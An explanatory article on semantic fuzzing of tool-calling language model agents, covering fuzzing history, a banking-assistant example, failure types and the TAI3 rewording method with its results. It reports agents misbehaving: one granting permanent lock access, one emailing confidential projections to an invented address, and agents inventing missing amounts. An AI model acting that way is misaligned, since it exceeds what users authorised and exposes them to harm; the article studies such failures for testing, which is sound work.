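# Semantic fuzzing of tool-calling language model agents

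## Fuzzing and tool-calling agents

Semantic fuzzing is a method for testing agents built on language models. An agent is a language model in a loop with software that runs the model's tool calls and returns the results. The tools let it do things a language model alone can't, such as look up an account or send an email. A semantic fuzzer generates many requests, tool arguments and tool results that vary in meaning or wording, and checks whether the agent still calls the right tools with the right arguments. The method comes from fuzzing, which researchers developed in the late 1980s to find faults in ordinary programs.

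### The fuzzing loop

A fuzzer repeatedly chooses an input, changes it, runs the program on the changed input, observes what happens, and keeps the input if it exposed a failure or caused new behavior. It often repeats this loop millions of times without a person deciding what to try next. The code that feeds in the inputs and records the outcome is called the harness, and one complete run with a fixed budget, target and configuration is called a campaign.

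Programmers tested programs on random data before the practice was called fuzzing; in the 1950s they used punched cards pulled from the trash. The word "fuzz" comes from a project that Barton Miller set his graduate operating-systems class at the University of Wisconsin in the autumn of 1988. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) recount in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* that one of them had logged on from home during a storm, and the rain put stray characters on the phone line that crashed programs. This led them to write a generator of random characters and feed its output, up to 100,000 bytes at a time, to 88 standard Unix programs. On the six versions of Unix that they tested broadly, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the programs crashed or hung. Their oracle, the rule that decides whether an observed behaviour is a failure, was coarse. It counted only crashes and endless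 loops as failures, so a program could pass even if its output was wrong.

That was black-box testing, where the generator had no information about the inside of the program. White-box testing analyses the code itself, for instance to work out which input would make the program take a particular branch. This can reach deep faults, but the analysis is slow. In grey-box testing, which falls between the two, the tester adds a little recording code to the program, runs the program at nearly full speed, and uses the recording to choose the next input.

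American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a fuzzer that Michal Zalewski released in 2013, made the grey-box approach standard. According to its guide, *american fuzzy lop*, AFL loads the user's starting files into a queue. It then loops through the queue, trimming each file as far as it can without changing the program's measured behaviour and mutating it repeatedly. Any variant that makes the program do something new joins the queue. Variants that crash or hang the program go into separate folders for a person to inspect.

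The measured behaviour is code coverage, a record of which parts of the program an input caused to run. A program consists of blocks of instructions with branches between them. A list of the blocks alone loses their order, so AFL records edges, the passages from one block to the next. AFL++'s *Technical Details*, a document that AFL's community-run successor keeps, illustrates the difference with two runs:

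- A → B → C → D → E, with the edges AB, BC, CD and DE
- A → B → D → C → E, with the edges AB, BD, DC and CE

Both runs visit the same five blocks, but they cross different edges, so AFL can tell them apart. AFL also counts how often a run crosses each edge, in coarse ranges. It treats a change from one execution of a block to two as new behavior, but not a change from 47 loop iterations to 48. AFL discards an input that adds no new edge and no new range, even if its full path is new. This limits the queue to between 1,000 and 10,000 entries for most programs.

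A test on GNU patch, a program that applies edits to text files, suggests how much feedback helps. The starting file reached 163 edges, and fuzzing without feedback reached 265. The fuzzer reached 1,130 edges when it kept inputs that reached new blocks, 2,070 when it kept those that reached new edges, and 2,597 with AFL's counts added. This was one program and one pass through the queue, but luck is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap. Coverage does not measure faults found, though. In a companion test without random mutations, AFL++ reports 2,040 edges and one crash for AFL's method, against 1,734 edges and no crash for edge coverage alone.

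The word "seed" has two unrelated meanings in this literature. Fuzzing papers and Zalewski's guide use it for a starting input from which the fuzzer makes variants. A random seed is the number that fixes the sequence a pseudorandom generator produces. The generator that Miller and colleagues wrote already accepted a random seed, so that a tester could repeat a run exactly. Two campaigns with the same starting inputs but different random seeds make different changes to the same files.

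### The agent loop

An agent has a loop of its own. Anthropic's *How tool use works* and OpenAI's *Function calling* describe nearly the same one, under different field names:

1. The application sends the model the user's request, together with a list of the available tools.
2. The model replies with text or with one or more tool calls. A tool call is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments.
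3. The application reads the call and runs the function.
4. The application sends the model the whole conversation so far, with the result added.
5. The model writes another tool call, which takes the loop back to step 3, or a final answer, which ends it.

Software around the model runs the tools, including those that run on the model provider's servers. The model receives a tool's name, a description in words, and a tool schema, which is a machine-readable list of the tool's arguments and their types, but not the tool's code. OpenAI inserts all this into the system message, the instructions that come before the conversation. Two tools with identical code but differently worded descriptions are therefore different tools to the model. If a rule exists only in the code, such as a daily limit on transfers, the model has no information about it until a call breaks the rule and returns an error.

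Schemas prevent some errors. OpenAI's strict mode makes a model's arguments fit the schema, provided the schema meets the mode's requirements. The model then can't pass a word where a number belongs, but it can still pass the wrong number.

Many agents now get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The agent's application sends a program called a server a `tools/list` message to get the names, descriptions and schemas of its tools, and a `tools/call` message to run one. The announcement of the July 2026 version reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Because MCP is a standard, a fuzzer that can read one server's schemas can read those of any other. The July version removed the opening handshake and the session, so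 a test harness can send a single tool call on its own. Servers report failed calls in a form meant for the model to read, and the MCP documentation recommends passing these errors on so that the model can correct its arguments and retry. A server can also reply that it needs more input, which lets a tool request a value that the model left out.

### A banking assistant and its trace

Take a banking assistant with two tools. `find_contact(name)` returns the account identifier of someone in the user's address book. `transfer_funds(account_id, amount, date)` schedules a payment, and its schema requires all three arguments, with the amount in euros. The system message gives the current date as Wednesday 2 December 2026. The user writes, "Send Maria 50 euros on Friday". A trace is the ordered record of a run's messages, tool calls, arguments and results, and a correct one goes like this:

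1. The model receives the request, the date and the two tool schemas.
2. It writes the call `find_contact(name="Maria")`.
3. The application runs the lookup and returns `{"name": "Maria Keller", "account_id": "AC-2041"}`.
4. The model writes the call `transfer_funds(account_id="AC-2041", amount=50, date="2026-12-04")`.
5. The application schedules the payment and returns `{"status": "scheduled"}`.
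6. The model reports that 50 euros will go to Maria Keller on Friday 4 December.

The three arguments in step 4 come from different sources, so any one of them can be wrong while the others are right. The model copies the account identifier from the lookup's result and the amount from the request, and it has to work out the date from the word "Friday" and the system message.

A fuzzer can act on this trace at three places: the user's request (step 1), the tool's arguments (steps 2 and 4) and the tool's result (steps 3 and 5).

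A change to the request tests the whole agent. "Maria gets fifty euros from me this Friday" should lead to the same two calls, while "Send Maria 60 euros on Friday" should change only one argument. Random changes to the bytes of the sentence would mostly produce typing errors, so fuzzers for agents change words and meanings instead. *TAI3* (2025) starts from a simple, unambiguous instruction and rewrites it in ways that keep the user's intent but make a mistake more likely. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) uses a language model to write a first prompt aimed at a particular sequence of tools, and to revise the prompt when the trace departs from that sequence. Both papers call the first input a seed.

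The harness can fuzz the arguments without the model by calling the tool directly with values that fit the schema but that the programmer may not have foreseen, such as a payment of 0.001 euros or a date last March. *ToFu* (2026) fuzzes tools this way and uses coverage to guide how it changes the calls, much as AFL does. It tests the tool's code, so a failure comes from the bank's software and not from the model.

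The third option is to let the model write its call and then alter the tool's response. The lookup might return two Marias, or time out. The agent should then ask which Maria the user means, or report the problem, and should not pay anyone yet. Deliberately making a tool fail or return wrong data is called fault injection, and *SSCBench* (2026) examines how far such tests count as evidence about tool-using agents. Fuzzing researchers used a version of this in 1995, when Miller, Koski and colleagues, in *Fuzz Revisited*, simulated a machine with no memory left to see whether programs checked the reply to a request for memory. This crashed almost half of the programs they tested.

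Agent fuzzing tests the agent, whoever or whatever writes the inputs. This differs from using a language model to fuzz ordinary software. For example, a language model can write odd image files for an image viewer, or the harness code that loads them. The viewer is then under test, it contains no language model, and a crash still counts as a bug. *ChainFuzzer* uses one language model to write the prompts and has one inside the agent, but only the agent's behaviour counts as a result.

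### Types of tool-calling failure

An agent that makes a mistake seldom crashes. It calls something, or doesn't, and answers politely either way. The failures to look for are these:

| Failure | Example with the banking assistant |
|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The user wants to know Maria's account number, and the agent calls `transfer_funds`. |
| Wrong argument | The agent sends 500 euros, or chooses Friday 11 December. |
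| Needless call | The user asks what an account identifier is, and the agent looks up a contact. |
| Missing call | The agent looks up Maria and reports the payment as scheduled, but never calls `transfer_funds`. |
| Failure to ask for missing information | The user writes "Send Maria some money on Friday", and the agent picks an amount. |

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers, describes a finer list of seven kinds of error, which separates wrong argument names and wrong argument types from wrong values and counts repeated calls as a separate error. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025) divides argument failures alone into five categories, including missing information and invented argument names. Where strict mode applies, it should mostly eliminate wrong names and types, leaving wrong values for a semantic fuzzer to find.

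A model that often makes needless tool calls can also skip necessary ones. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 750 tasks that needed a tool and 250 that did not. The best of them, Grok-4.3, skipped the tool in 11.8% of the tasks that needed one. Most models hardly ever made a needless call, but Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, made one in 77.7% of the tasks that didn't need a tool. It also skipped the tool in 24.2% of the tasks that did.

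Models differ just as much in how often they fail to ask for missing information. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* warns that a Claude model may fill in New York if a user asks "What's the weather?" without naming a place. The larger Opus models are much more likely to ask than the Sonnet models. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Calibration is the Bottleneck*, using 200 conversations that lacked a required argument. GPT-5.4 asked for the argument at some point in 44% of them and Gemini 3 Pro in 85%. An xLAM model, trained specifically for tool calling, asked in only 19.5%, although its overall accuracy on the benchmark was 71.8%. Neither this comparison nor Soni's ranking includes the GPT-6 models, so the percentages describe an earlier generation.

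The xLAM model scores high overall because the user in these conversations supplies the missing value one turn later. The agent then repeats the call correctly, so a test of the final state passes even if the agent made up a value the first time. With a bank transfer, a payment with the made-up value might already have gone out.

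## How semantic fuzzing differs from byte-level fuzzing

AFL is a byte-level fuzzer, which means that it changes the raw bytes of a program's input without regard to their meaning. When the system under test is an agent, byte-level and semantic fuzzing differ on five points:

| | Byte-level fuzzing | Semantic fuzzing of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The bytes of a file or message | The wording or meaning of a request, a tool argument or a tool result |
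| Valid inputs | Anything that the program's parser and later checks accept | Anything that a real user or tool might plausibly send |
| Feedback | Code coverage | The trace, with its tool calls and arguments |
| Failure | A crash, a hang or a memory error | A wrong, needless or missing tool call |
| Cost of one test | Less than a millisecond on a fast target | Several seconds and several model calls |

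### One request, four changes

Suppose that the bank's app passes on the request from the earlier example as a message in JSON, a common text format for structured data:

`{"message": "Send Maria 50 euros on Friday"}`

The message is 44 bytes long, so a byte-level fuzzer has 352 bits to flip. Flipping the top bit of any byte produces text that isn't valid in UTF-8, the usual encoding, so one flip in eight fails when the application decodes the message. Other flips in the braces, quotation marks or field name make the JSON parser reject the message or leave the application unable to find the "message" field. Most of the remaining flips put a typo in the sentence, such as "Marha", and the model may correct the name or look up a contact who doesn't exist.

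A few flips change the meaning. One turns "Send" into "Sent", so the user is now reporting a payment and the agent should schedule nothing. Another turns the space after "50" into a zero, so the amount becomes "500euros". Both would make good tests, but a byte-level fuzzer can't use them because it has no record that the correct behaviour has changed. It therefore has nothing to compare the agent's tool calls with.

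A grammar-based change avoids the broken messages. A grammar is a set of rules for building valid text, and one for this request might require "Send" followed by a name, an amount and a day, each from a list. Replacing the name gives "Send Jonas 50 euros on Friday". The parser accepts this message, and the agent calls `find_contact`. But the grammar doesn't cover the contents of the user's address book, so there may be no contact called Jonas. In that case, the lookup returns nothing and the agent never gets to the payment.

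A schema-valid change alters the tool call. For example, the harness might call `transfer_funds(account_id="AC-9999", amount=50, date="2026-12-04")` without involving the model. All three arguments are present and have the right types, so the call passes schema validation and reaches the bank's own code, which should reject it if the account doesn't exist.

Changing one word to make the request "Send Maria 50 euros every Friday" changes its meaning, but the input will still pass any parser or schema check. `transfer_funds` schedules a single payment, so the agent should explain this or ask what to do. An agent that schedules one payment and reports a weekly one has failed. The input reaches the point where the model chooses a tool call, and the tester can specify the correct behaviour in advance because the fuzzer made the change deliberately.

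Fuzzing researchers have long sorted inputs by how far they get through a program. *Zest* (2018), a paper by Rohan Padhye and colleagues on testing ordinary programs, separates three levels of validity. An input may fail to parse, it may parse but fail the program's checks on its content, as the payment to AC-9999 does, or it may pass both stages and reach the program's main work. Testing agents requires a further level, because a request can pass every check and still be one that no user would send, which no parser can detect. In *No Attack Required* (2026), Li, Wen and colleagues fuzz agent skills, which are folders of written instructions and optional scripts that an agent loads for a particular task. They want only requests that an honest user might make, so a separate language model discards any that look like attacks before the agent runs.

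### From grammars to stored choices

Fuzzers for ordinary software moved from bytes towards meaning in several steps. Grammars let fuzzers generate inputs that parse, but they are bad at handling rules that connect distant parts of an input. Vikram (2026), in *Fuzzing with Agents?*, gives an example from a compiler for ChocoPy, a small typed version of Python. One of the compiler's checks runs only if a program defines a class that redefines a method inherited from another class. A program generated at random from the grammar will parse, but it will hardly ever contain such a class.

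A generator, a function that builds an input through a series of random choices, is more flexible than a grammar. Because it is ordinary code, it can keep a list of the classes it has already defined and make a new class inherit from one of them. *Generator-Based Fuzzers with Type-Based Targeted Mutation* (2024) treats grammars and generators as alternative ways to produce structured input, and warns that results depend on what the generators produce and how their developers define them. Csmith, a generator for testing C compilers, writes C programs that avoid undefined behaviour. It finds bugs that random changes miss, without using coverage or mutation. Such generators take a lot of work to write, and each serves only one kind of target.

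A plain generator also starts afresh every time. If it happens to produce an input that reaches new code, it can't make small variations on it, which is what makes AFL effective. Zest combines the two by storing the generator's choices as bytes and mutating those. Here is a small generator for files of payments:

```
def payment_file(choose):
    payments = []
    for _ in range(1 + choose(3)):
        name = ["Maria", "Jonas", "Aisha"][choose(3)]
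        amount = 10 + 10 * choose(9)
        payments.append({"to": name, "amount": amount})
    return payments
```

Each call to `choose(n)` returns a whole number from 0 to n − 1. Normally the number would be random. In a version that works like Zest, `choose` reads the next stored byte, divides it by n and returns the remainder. Take the stored bytes 1, 0, 4, 2, 1:

1. The first byte, 1, gives two payments.
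2. The bytes 0 and 4 give 50 euros to Maria.
3. The bytes 2 and 1 give 20 euros to Aisha.

An ordinary byte-level fuzzer can now change these five bytes, and every change produces a well-formed file. If the 4 becomes a 5, Maria gets 60 euros. If it becomes 200, she gets 30, because 200 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 9. Changing the first byte to 0 removes Aisha's payment, and changing it to 2 adds a third payment, for which the fuzzer must supply two more bytes. The same bytes always give the same file, so the fuzzer can keep a useful sequence and mutate it further. Zest uses code coverage and validity to decide which sequences to keep.

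A small change to the bytes can make a large change to the input. In a larger generator, an early byte may determine which part of the code runs next, so changing it gives every later byte a different purpose. Vikram calls this the havoc effect, and it undermines the gradual search that coverage guidance relies on. *BeDivFuzz* (2022) reduces the problem by keeping structural choices, such as the number of payments, in one sequence and values, such as names and amounts, in another. The fuzzer can then change the amounts without disturbing the structure.

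A generator that follows the rules of a format may still produce mostly invalid input for a particular program. Padhye and colleagues found that only 0.09% of the documents from a simple XML generator were valid for Maven, a tool that builds Java software from an XML project file. The documents were correct XML, but Maven requires particular elements in particular places.

### Generators written by coding agents

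The search might matter less if the generator contained more knowledge of the program. Vikram and Padhye tested this idea with Gentoo, a system that gives a coding agent the source code of a Java library, a terminal and one hour to write a generator for it. They compared the agent's generators with human-written generators from earlier research on seven libraries. Each generator ran for three hours with Zest's coverage guidance and mutation, and for three hours with purely random choices.

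The agents' generators covered more code branches than the human-written ones on six of the seven libraries, and the difference was statistically significant on four. Adding coverage guidance and mutation to the agents' generators made almost no difference. Across Gentoo's three versions, the average change in coverage ranged from −0.1% to +2.0% and was not significant on any library. The same additions increased the human-written generators' coverage by an average of 40%, and the gain was significant on all seven libraries.

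One library, which decompresses BZip2 files, accounts for much of that average. Its human-written generator produced random bytes, and guidance improved the generator's coverage by 229%. The average gain for the other six libraries is only 8 or 9%. The agent's generator for the BZip2 library wrote the file header, checksums and compression tables itself, so there was little left to discover through mutation.

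Vikram concludes that a generator with enough knowledge of its target makes coverage guidance largely unnecessary. The results for BCEL, a library that reads compiled Java programs, don't fully fit this conclusion. The agents' generators achieved 54% less branch coverage there than the human-written one. They assembled files byte by byte, and many of these files failed early in the parser. The human author had used the library's own functions for building valid files, which the agents didn't use even though they had the source code. Guidance should have helped such weak generators a lot, but it brought no significant gain there either, so good generators can't be the whole explanation. The study measured branch coverage, not bugs found. The coding agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and newer, more capable models may well avoid the mistake made on BCEL.

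Writing a generator cost between $7.54 and $12.84 on average, and the fuzzing then needed no model. *Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026) takes a similar approach. It uses a language model once, before fuzzing starts, to turn sample inputs into templates with typed gaps. On average across 21 input languages, 96% of the mutated inputs were valid. One version of Gentoo depends on tools for analysing Java code, and the paper criticises Gentoo for this, but the simplest version reached similar coverage without that analysis.

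### What changes when a language model reads the input

All these methods rely on the program rejecting bad input and running different code for different input. A language model accepts almost any text, so the tester gets no parser error when an input is useless. The agent will answer a request full of random characters as fluently as a normal one. If the answer is wrong, the tester learns only how the agent handles a message that nobody is likely to send.

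In *ToolFuzz*, Milev, Balunović and colleagues (2025) ran AFL on an agent tool for several hours, and it didn't produce a single input that resembled a realistic use of an agent. They mention the trial in one sentence of their introduction, without naming the tool or describing the set-up, so it is more an illustration than a measurement. The result is what one would expect, because AFL looks for inputs that reach new code, and its feedback doesn't reward a sentence for sounding like a request. It might still have found real crashes in the tool. Milev and colleagues add that random strings are probably unlike anything a language model saw in training. Their own fuzzer has a language model write the requests.

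Code coverage loses most of its value too. Whether the banking assistant sends 50 euros or 500, the application runs the same code. Measuring coverage in the program that runs the model doesn't help either, because that program does much the same arithmetic whatever the text is about. Coverage would show when the agent calls a different tool, since each tool has its own code, but the trace already records the call and its arguments. Li and colleagues therefore replaced code coverage with a score based on the trace.

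AFL also relies on making small changes, because a slight variation on a file that reached new code will often reach it again. But *ChainFuzzer* points out that a small change to an agent's prompt can lead to a different tool, different arguments and a different outcome. The same prompt can also give different results on different runs, so Li and colleagues run each input three times.

These repetitions are slow. Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Fuzzing*, give the speed of AFL++ as over 3,000 executions per second. Li and colleagues' fuzzer took an average of 11 minutes per skill to try at most 50 inputs, or at most 150 runs of the agent. AFL++ would complete about two million executions in that time. A byte-level fuzzer is fast enough to work even when nearly all its inputs are invalid. If only 0.09% were valid, as with Maven, a fuzzer running 3,000 inputs per second would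 still try two or three valid ones every second. At that rate of validity, a fuzzer limited to 150 runs would most likely try none.

Readable text alone isn't enough either. Li and colleagues' fuzzer has a language model rewrite requests to suit the rule under test, and uses earlier results to choose the goals and the kinds of change. It found violations of the skills' written rules in 17 of 50 skills. When they replaced the rewrites with random paraphrases from a fixed set of templates, it found violations in 8. When they instead chose the goals and kinds of change at random, it found violations in 11. So guidance helped here, whereas it hardly helped the generators in Vikram's study. Fifty skills is a small sample, but the difference has a plausible explanation. A coding agent can read a Java library's source and work out which inputs will reach which code, but nobody can yet read a language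 model's weights that way, so a fuzzer has to learn from the agent's behaviour.

### Overlaps, and other uses of the term

Agents contain a lot of ordinary code, and byte-level fuzzing remains a good way to test it. The application has to parse the model's tool calls, and a tool may open PDF files or archives from untrusted sources. In the experiments with Zest, AFL covered the parsers best, because the malformed input it generates exercises their error handling.

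Some fuzzers combine both methods. *ToFu* feeds the output of a byte-level engine to a decoder that turns bytes into tool arguments of the right types, much like the payment generator above. Without the decoder, the schema check would reject many of the changed calls before they reached the tool's code. Lu and colleagues instead convert a file's bytes to hexadecimal text, ask a language model for a promising change, and pass the result to AFL++, a byte-level fuzzer. Because the model is slow, AFL++ keeps making its own random changes while the model runs.

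Many of these projects describe themselves as semantic, but they mean different things by it:

- Padhye and colleagues, who published Zest in 2019 as *Semantic Fuzzing with Zest*, mean the part of an ordinary program that the fuzzer reaches. Compiler writers call the checks behind the parser semantic analysis.
- Lu and colleagues mean the way the fuzzer chooses its changes, which draws on a model's knowledge of file formats. The program under test is again an ordinary one.
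- *ToFu* uses the word for the bugs. A tool accepts a valid call and returns normally, but does something its description rules out, such as reading a file outside the permitted folder.
- Li and colleagues apply it to the changes in a user's request, with an agent under test. This is closest to the meaning used here.

The differences matter when comparing results. *ToFu* reports 253 confirmed bugs, all in tool code. Li and colleagues report that agents broke the written rules of 120 out of 402 skills after ordinary requests. Neither number measures how often an agent picks the wrong tool or argument.

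## Building and rewording requests from tool specifications

A language model can write test requests using only a tool's documentation, which gives the name, type and meaning of each argument. *TAI3* works this way. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe every step in *INTENTEST*, a preprint that uses the system's earlier name. The fuzzer looks for errors an agent makes when handling everyday requests, not for ways to attack the agent.

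### Dividing the arguments into cells

The method starts from equivalence class partitioning, a standard technique in software testing. The tester divides the possible values of an input into classes that the program should treat alike, and then tries one value from each. If a program takes the month as a whole number, 1 to 12 form one class and the numbers outside that range another. An agent's user can also write "last month", which means nothing without a date. *TAI3* therefore begins by sorting the values of each argument into three categories, according to what the agent should do:

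- **Valid:** make the call with the right value.
- **Invalid:** reject the request or warn the user.
- **Underspecified:** ask for the missing information.

Feng and colleagues give an example of each from a smart lock controlled by an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. When the user asked for an hour's access for Tom the next morning, the agent gave the date as 29 February 2022, which doesn't exist. When the user asked for weekly access, which the tool doesn't support, the agent granted permanent access. When the user asked for access "tomorrow" without giving times, the agent granted access for the whole day.

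A language model then splits each category into classes. For each class it writes a short description, a pattern that matches the values and an example. The prompt tells it not to create too many. One class of one argument is a cell. For the banking assistant's `transfer_funds`, the cells might look like this:

| Argument | Valid | Invalid | Underspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| `account_id` | A contact's name ("Maria"); an account identifier ("AC-2041") | A name that isn't in the address book ("Jonas"); an identifier with a missing digit ("AC-204") | No recipient |
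| `amount` | Whole euros ("50 euros"); euros and cents ("49.90 euros") | Zero; a negative amount | No amount ("some money") |
| `date` | A weekday ("Friday"); a calendar date ("4 December") | A date in the past ("last Friday"); a repeating date ("every Friday") | No date |

That makes 15 cells. The paper's partition of a similar tool, `TransferFunds`, also has 15 classes, of which six are valid, six invalid and three underspecified.

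The categories aren't always right. In the paper's partition of a bill-payment tool, a date written as 06/15/2025 is invalid because the tool wants 2025-06-15. But a user might well write the date that way, and a good agent would convert it. Under the rule for invalid values, the agent should reject the date or warn the user, so a test of this category could count helpful behaviour as an error.

### Rewording a request without changing its intent

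For each cell, a language model picks a value from the class and uses it in a simple request, which becomes the starting input. The fuzzer records the intended value separately to compare it later with the agent's behaviour. For the cell of whole-euro amounts, the request might be "Send Maria 50 euros on Friday", with the recorded intent `amount = 50`.

The fuzzer then prompts a language model to reword the request so that it is more likely to confuse the agent, but a person could still understand it after careful thought. The rewording must not change the intended value or any other argument. In a separate step, a language model checks whether the new request still matches the original intent, and the fuzzer discards any rewording that fails. Feng and colleagues argue that comparing a request with a known intent is easier than working out the intent from scratch.

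Here are three possible rewordings of the banking request:

1. "I owe Maria fifty euros. Can you send it to her on Friday?" This keeps the intent.
2. "Maria paid 30 euros for my train ticket and 20 for my lunch. Pay her back on Friday." This keeps it too, but the agent has to add up the amount.
3. "Maria paid 30 euros for my train ticket and 20 for our lunch. Pay her back on Friday." The fuzzer must discard this one. The 20 euros now seem to cover Maria's lunch as well, so the user probably owes her 40. If an agent sent 40 euros, a test that expected 50 would wrongly record an error.

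The last two differ by a single word, so the number of changed words doesn't reliably show whether the intent stayed the same. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) found the same in coding requests. Asking a model to "write" a function often led to a tool call, while asking it to "discuss" the function could produce a text reply. The text reply is reasonable and shouldn't count as a failure, because the request is different.

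### Ranking the rewordings and remembering what worked

Running an agent is slow, so *TAI3* writes more rewordings than it runs. A small language model ranks them by how hard it is to recover the original intent from each one:

score(u′) = Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | u′, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁; θ)

Here u′ is the reworded request, t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens (short pieces of text) that make up the recorded intent, and θ stands for the small model's parameters. The model assigns a probability to each token, given the rewording followed by the intent's earlier tokens. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the log probability of the whole intent. A score near zero means the small model can easily recover the intent. *TAI3* runs the rewordings with the lowest scores, on the assumption that they will also confuse the agent.

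Suppose the intent consists of the tokens `amount`, `=` and `50`, and the small model assigns probabilities of 0.95 and 0.99 to the first two after both rewordings. If it assigns `50` a probability of 0.9 after the first rewording and 0.3 after the second, the scores are −0.17 and −1.27. The second rewording therefore has priority. Scores are only comparable between rewordings of the same request, because a longer intent adds more negative terms.

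Feng and colleagues tested the ranking by generating 15 rewordings of each request and running five. The five that the small model ranked highest exposed errors in more cells than five chosen at random. They also did better than the last five from 15 rounds in which the rewording model criticised and revised its own work.

When a rewording exposes an error, *TAI3* saves a one-sentence description of the technique if a language model judges it to be new. One saved technique splits an amount across two sentences so that the agent has to do arithmetic, as in the second rewording above. The fuzzer files each technique by argument type and category, and shows the rewording model the three most relevant ones next time. Showing one, five or seven worked less well. Techniques carried over well between subject areas, such as from finance to logistics, but mostly not between argument types. The main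 exception was that techniques for yes/no arguments also worked on arguments with a fixed list of options.

### What the rewordings exposed

Feng and colleagues compared *TAI3* with a simple baseline, SelfRef, on 80 tools with 233 parameters in finance, healthcare, smart homes, logistics and office work. The tools came from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates them. SelfRef rewords a request, tries it on the agent, reflects on why the agent wasn't confused, and rewords it again. Both methods could send the agent five requests per cell.

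The main measure was the share of cells in which at least one of the five requests exposed an error. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, with SelfRef's percentage first and *TAI3*'s second:

| Domain | Valid | Invalid | Underspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 41.5 → 61.0 | 65.9 → 73.2 | 61.0 → 65.9 |
| Healthcare | 53.2 → 55.3 | 44.7 → 57.4 | 48.9 → 57.4 |
| Smart home | 63.0 → 72.2 | 57.4 → 63.0 | 61.1 → 63.0 |
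| Logistics | 61.0 → 63.4 | 56.1 → 58.5 | 56.1 → 63.4 |
| Office | 58.0 → 64.0 | 50.0 → 57.3 | 64.0 → 74.0 |

The largest gain in the experiment was 19.5 percentage points, for valid finance requests, although the paper's text gives the maximum for valid requests as 15.5. *TAI3* did better in all 45 comparisons (five domains, three categories and three models), but the median gain was only 5 points.

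These percentages come from small counts. Nearly all the finance figures are whole numbers divided by 41, so the largest gain corresponds to a rise from 17 cells to 25. The denominators for the other domains are 47, 54, 41 and 50, and all five add up to 233, the number of parameters. This suggests that the experiment used one cell per parameter in each category instead of every class. If so, a typical gain is two or three cells, and the gain for valid healthcare requests is one.

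The second measure was the average number of requests needed to find the first error. *TAI3* reduced it by up to 12% for underspecified requests. With a limit of five requests, that saves less than one request per cell.

For valid requests, SelfRef exposed errors in 55.6% of cells overall. Adding only the ranking raised this to 60.8%, adding only the memory of saved techniques raised it to 58.3%, and the full system reached 63.5%.

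None of these percentages is the share of requests that fail. If each request had an independent 17% chance of exposing an error, five requests would expose at least one in about 61% of cells. *TAI3* also searches only for wordings that make the agent do worse. *The Wording Effect* (2026), a study of ordinary benchmarks, instead keeps every rewording that passes validation and reports the worst, original and best accuracy, which also shows how much a lucky wording can help.

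Feng and colleagues also found errors outside simulated tools when they copied some of their requests by hand into Proxy, a commercial email assistant. One request was to send confidential financial projections in reply to an email from Sarah. Proxy instead wrote a new email and sent the projections to an address it had made up.

Existing benchmarks covered few of the cells. Agent-SafetyBench's 60 test cases for its `send_email` tool covered only 4 of the tool's 35 cells. ToolEmu's four cases for `TransferFunds` covered all three underspecified cells, two of the six valid ones and none of the six invalid ones. None of the 12 ToolEmu tools in the comparison had a test with an invalid value. The comparison somewhat favours *TAI3*, because GPT-4o generated the cells and then sorted the benchmarks' cases into them, and neither benchmark was designed to cover every kind of argument. Still, a tool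 can clearly have 60 tests that make much the same request. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents, similarly warns that measuring the share of tools a test suite calls counts one trivial call as much as many varied ones.

### Rewording tests from 2026

Newer models still make more mistakes when the wording changes. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They succeeded in 97.9% of tasks with the original requests, but in 77.3% when the requests were changed to be indirect, incomplete, contradictory or full of distracting details. Success rates on the changed requests ranged from 70.0% to 80.9% across the models. In about nine in ten of these failures, the model's first mistake was choosing the wrong tool.

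Some of these changes alter what the user asks for, but the scoring still requires the original tool call. If the new request is underspecified, an agent that asked for the missing detail would fail, whereas *TAI3* would count the same question as correct. The 77.3% therefore reflects both robustness to wording and willingness to guess.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, had GPT-4o reword each task five times as a hurried user might, with typos and abbreviations. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and divided each model's accuracy on the reworded tasks by its accuracy on the originals. Models varied widely in their sensitivity to wording, and the latest ones generally showed only modest improvements. Most models performed well despite failing tools and changed data formats,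 so rewording showed clearer differences between them.

The wording of a tool's description also affects whether the model calls it. In an example from *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a user wanted to book a meeting with all employees who weren't travelling. When one tool's description was reworded without changing its meaning, the model concluded that the tool couldn't filter people by travel and made no call. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) found that Phi-4, a small open model, called a tool in 45%, 92% or 77% of its tasks on graphs, depending on which of three descriptions it received. A fuzzer that takes its cells from the documentation should therefore vary the documentation too.

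### When the intent check makes a mistake

*TAI3* relies on a language model to detect when a rewording has changed the intent. If the model misses a change, the later steps make the problem worse. The fuzzer ranks requests higher when the original intent is hard to recover, and it is even harder to recover from a request that no longer expresses it. "Our lunch" would probably score lower than "my lunch", so the fuzzer would be more likely to run it. If the agent then sent 40 euros, the fuzzer would record an error and might save the technique for other requests.

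Some of the saved techniques in the paper suggest that the test can fail an agent for asking a reasonable question. One replaces a clear preference for a travel class with vague words that imply more comfort. Even if the original request was valid, the new one may be underspecified, since "something more comfortable" could mean premium economy or business class. A careful agent would ask which, and would fail the test. Another technique hints that a bank account may be out of date, which is also a good reason to ask before paying.

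The judge's answer can also depend on how the tester words the question. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 language-model judges on four tasks. For almost every judge and task, the judge's verdicts agreed less across reworded prompts than across repeats of the same prompt. Feng and colleagues check that their rewordings read about as naturally as the starting requests, but the sentence about "our lunch" also reads naturally.

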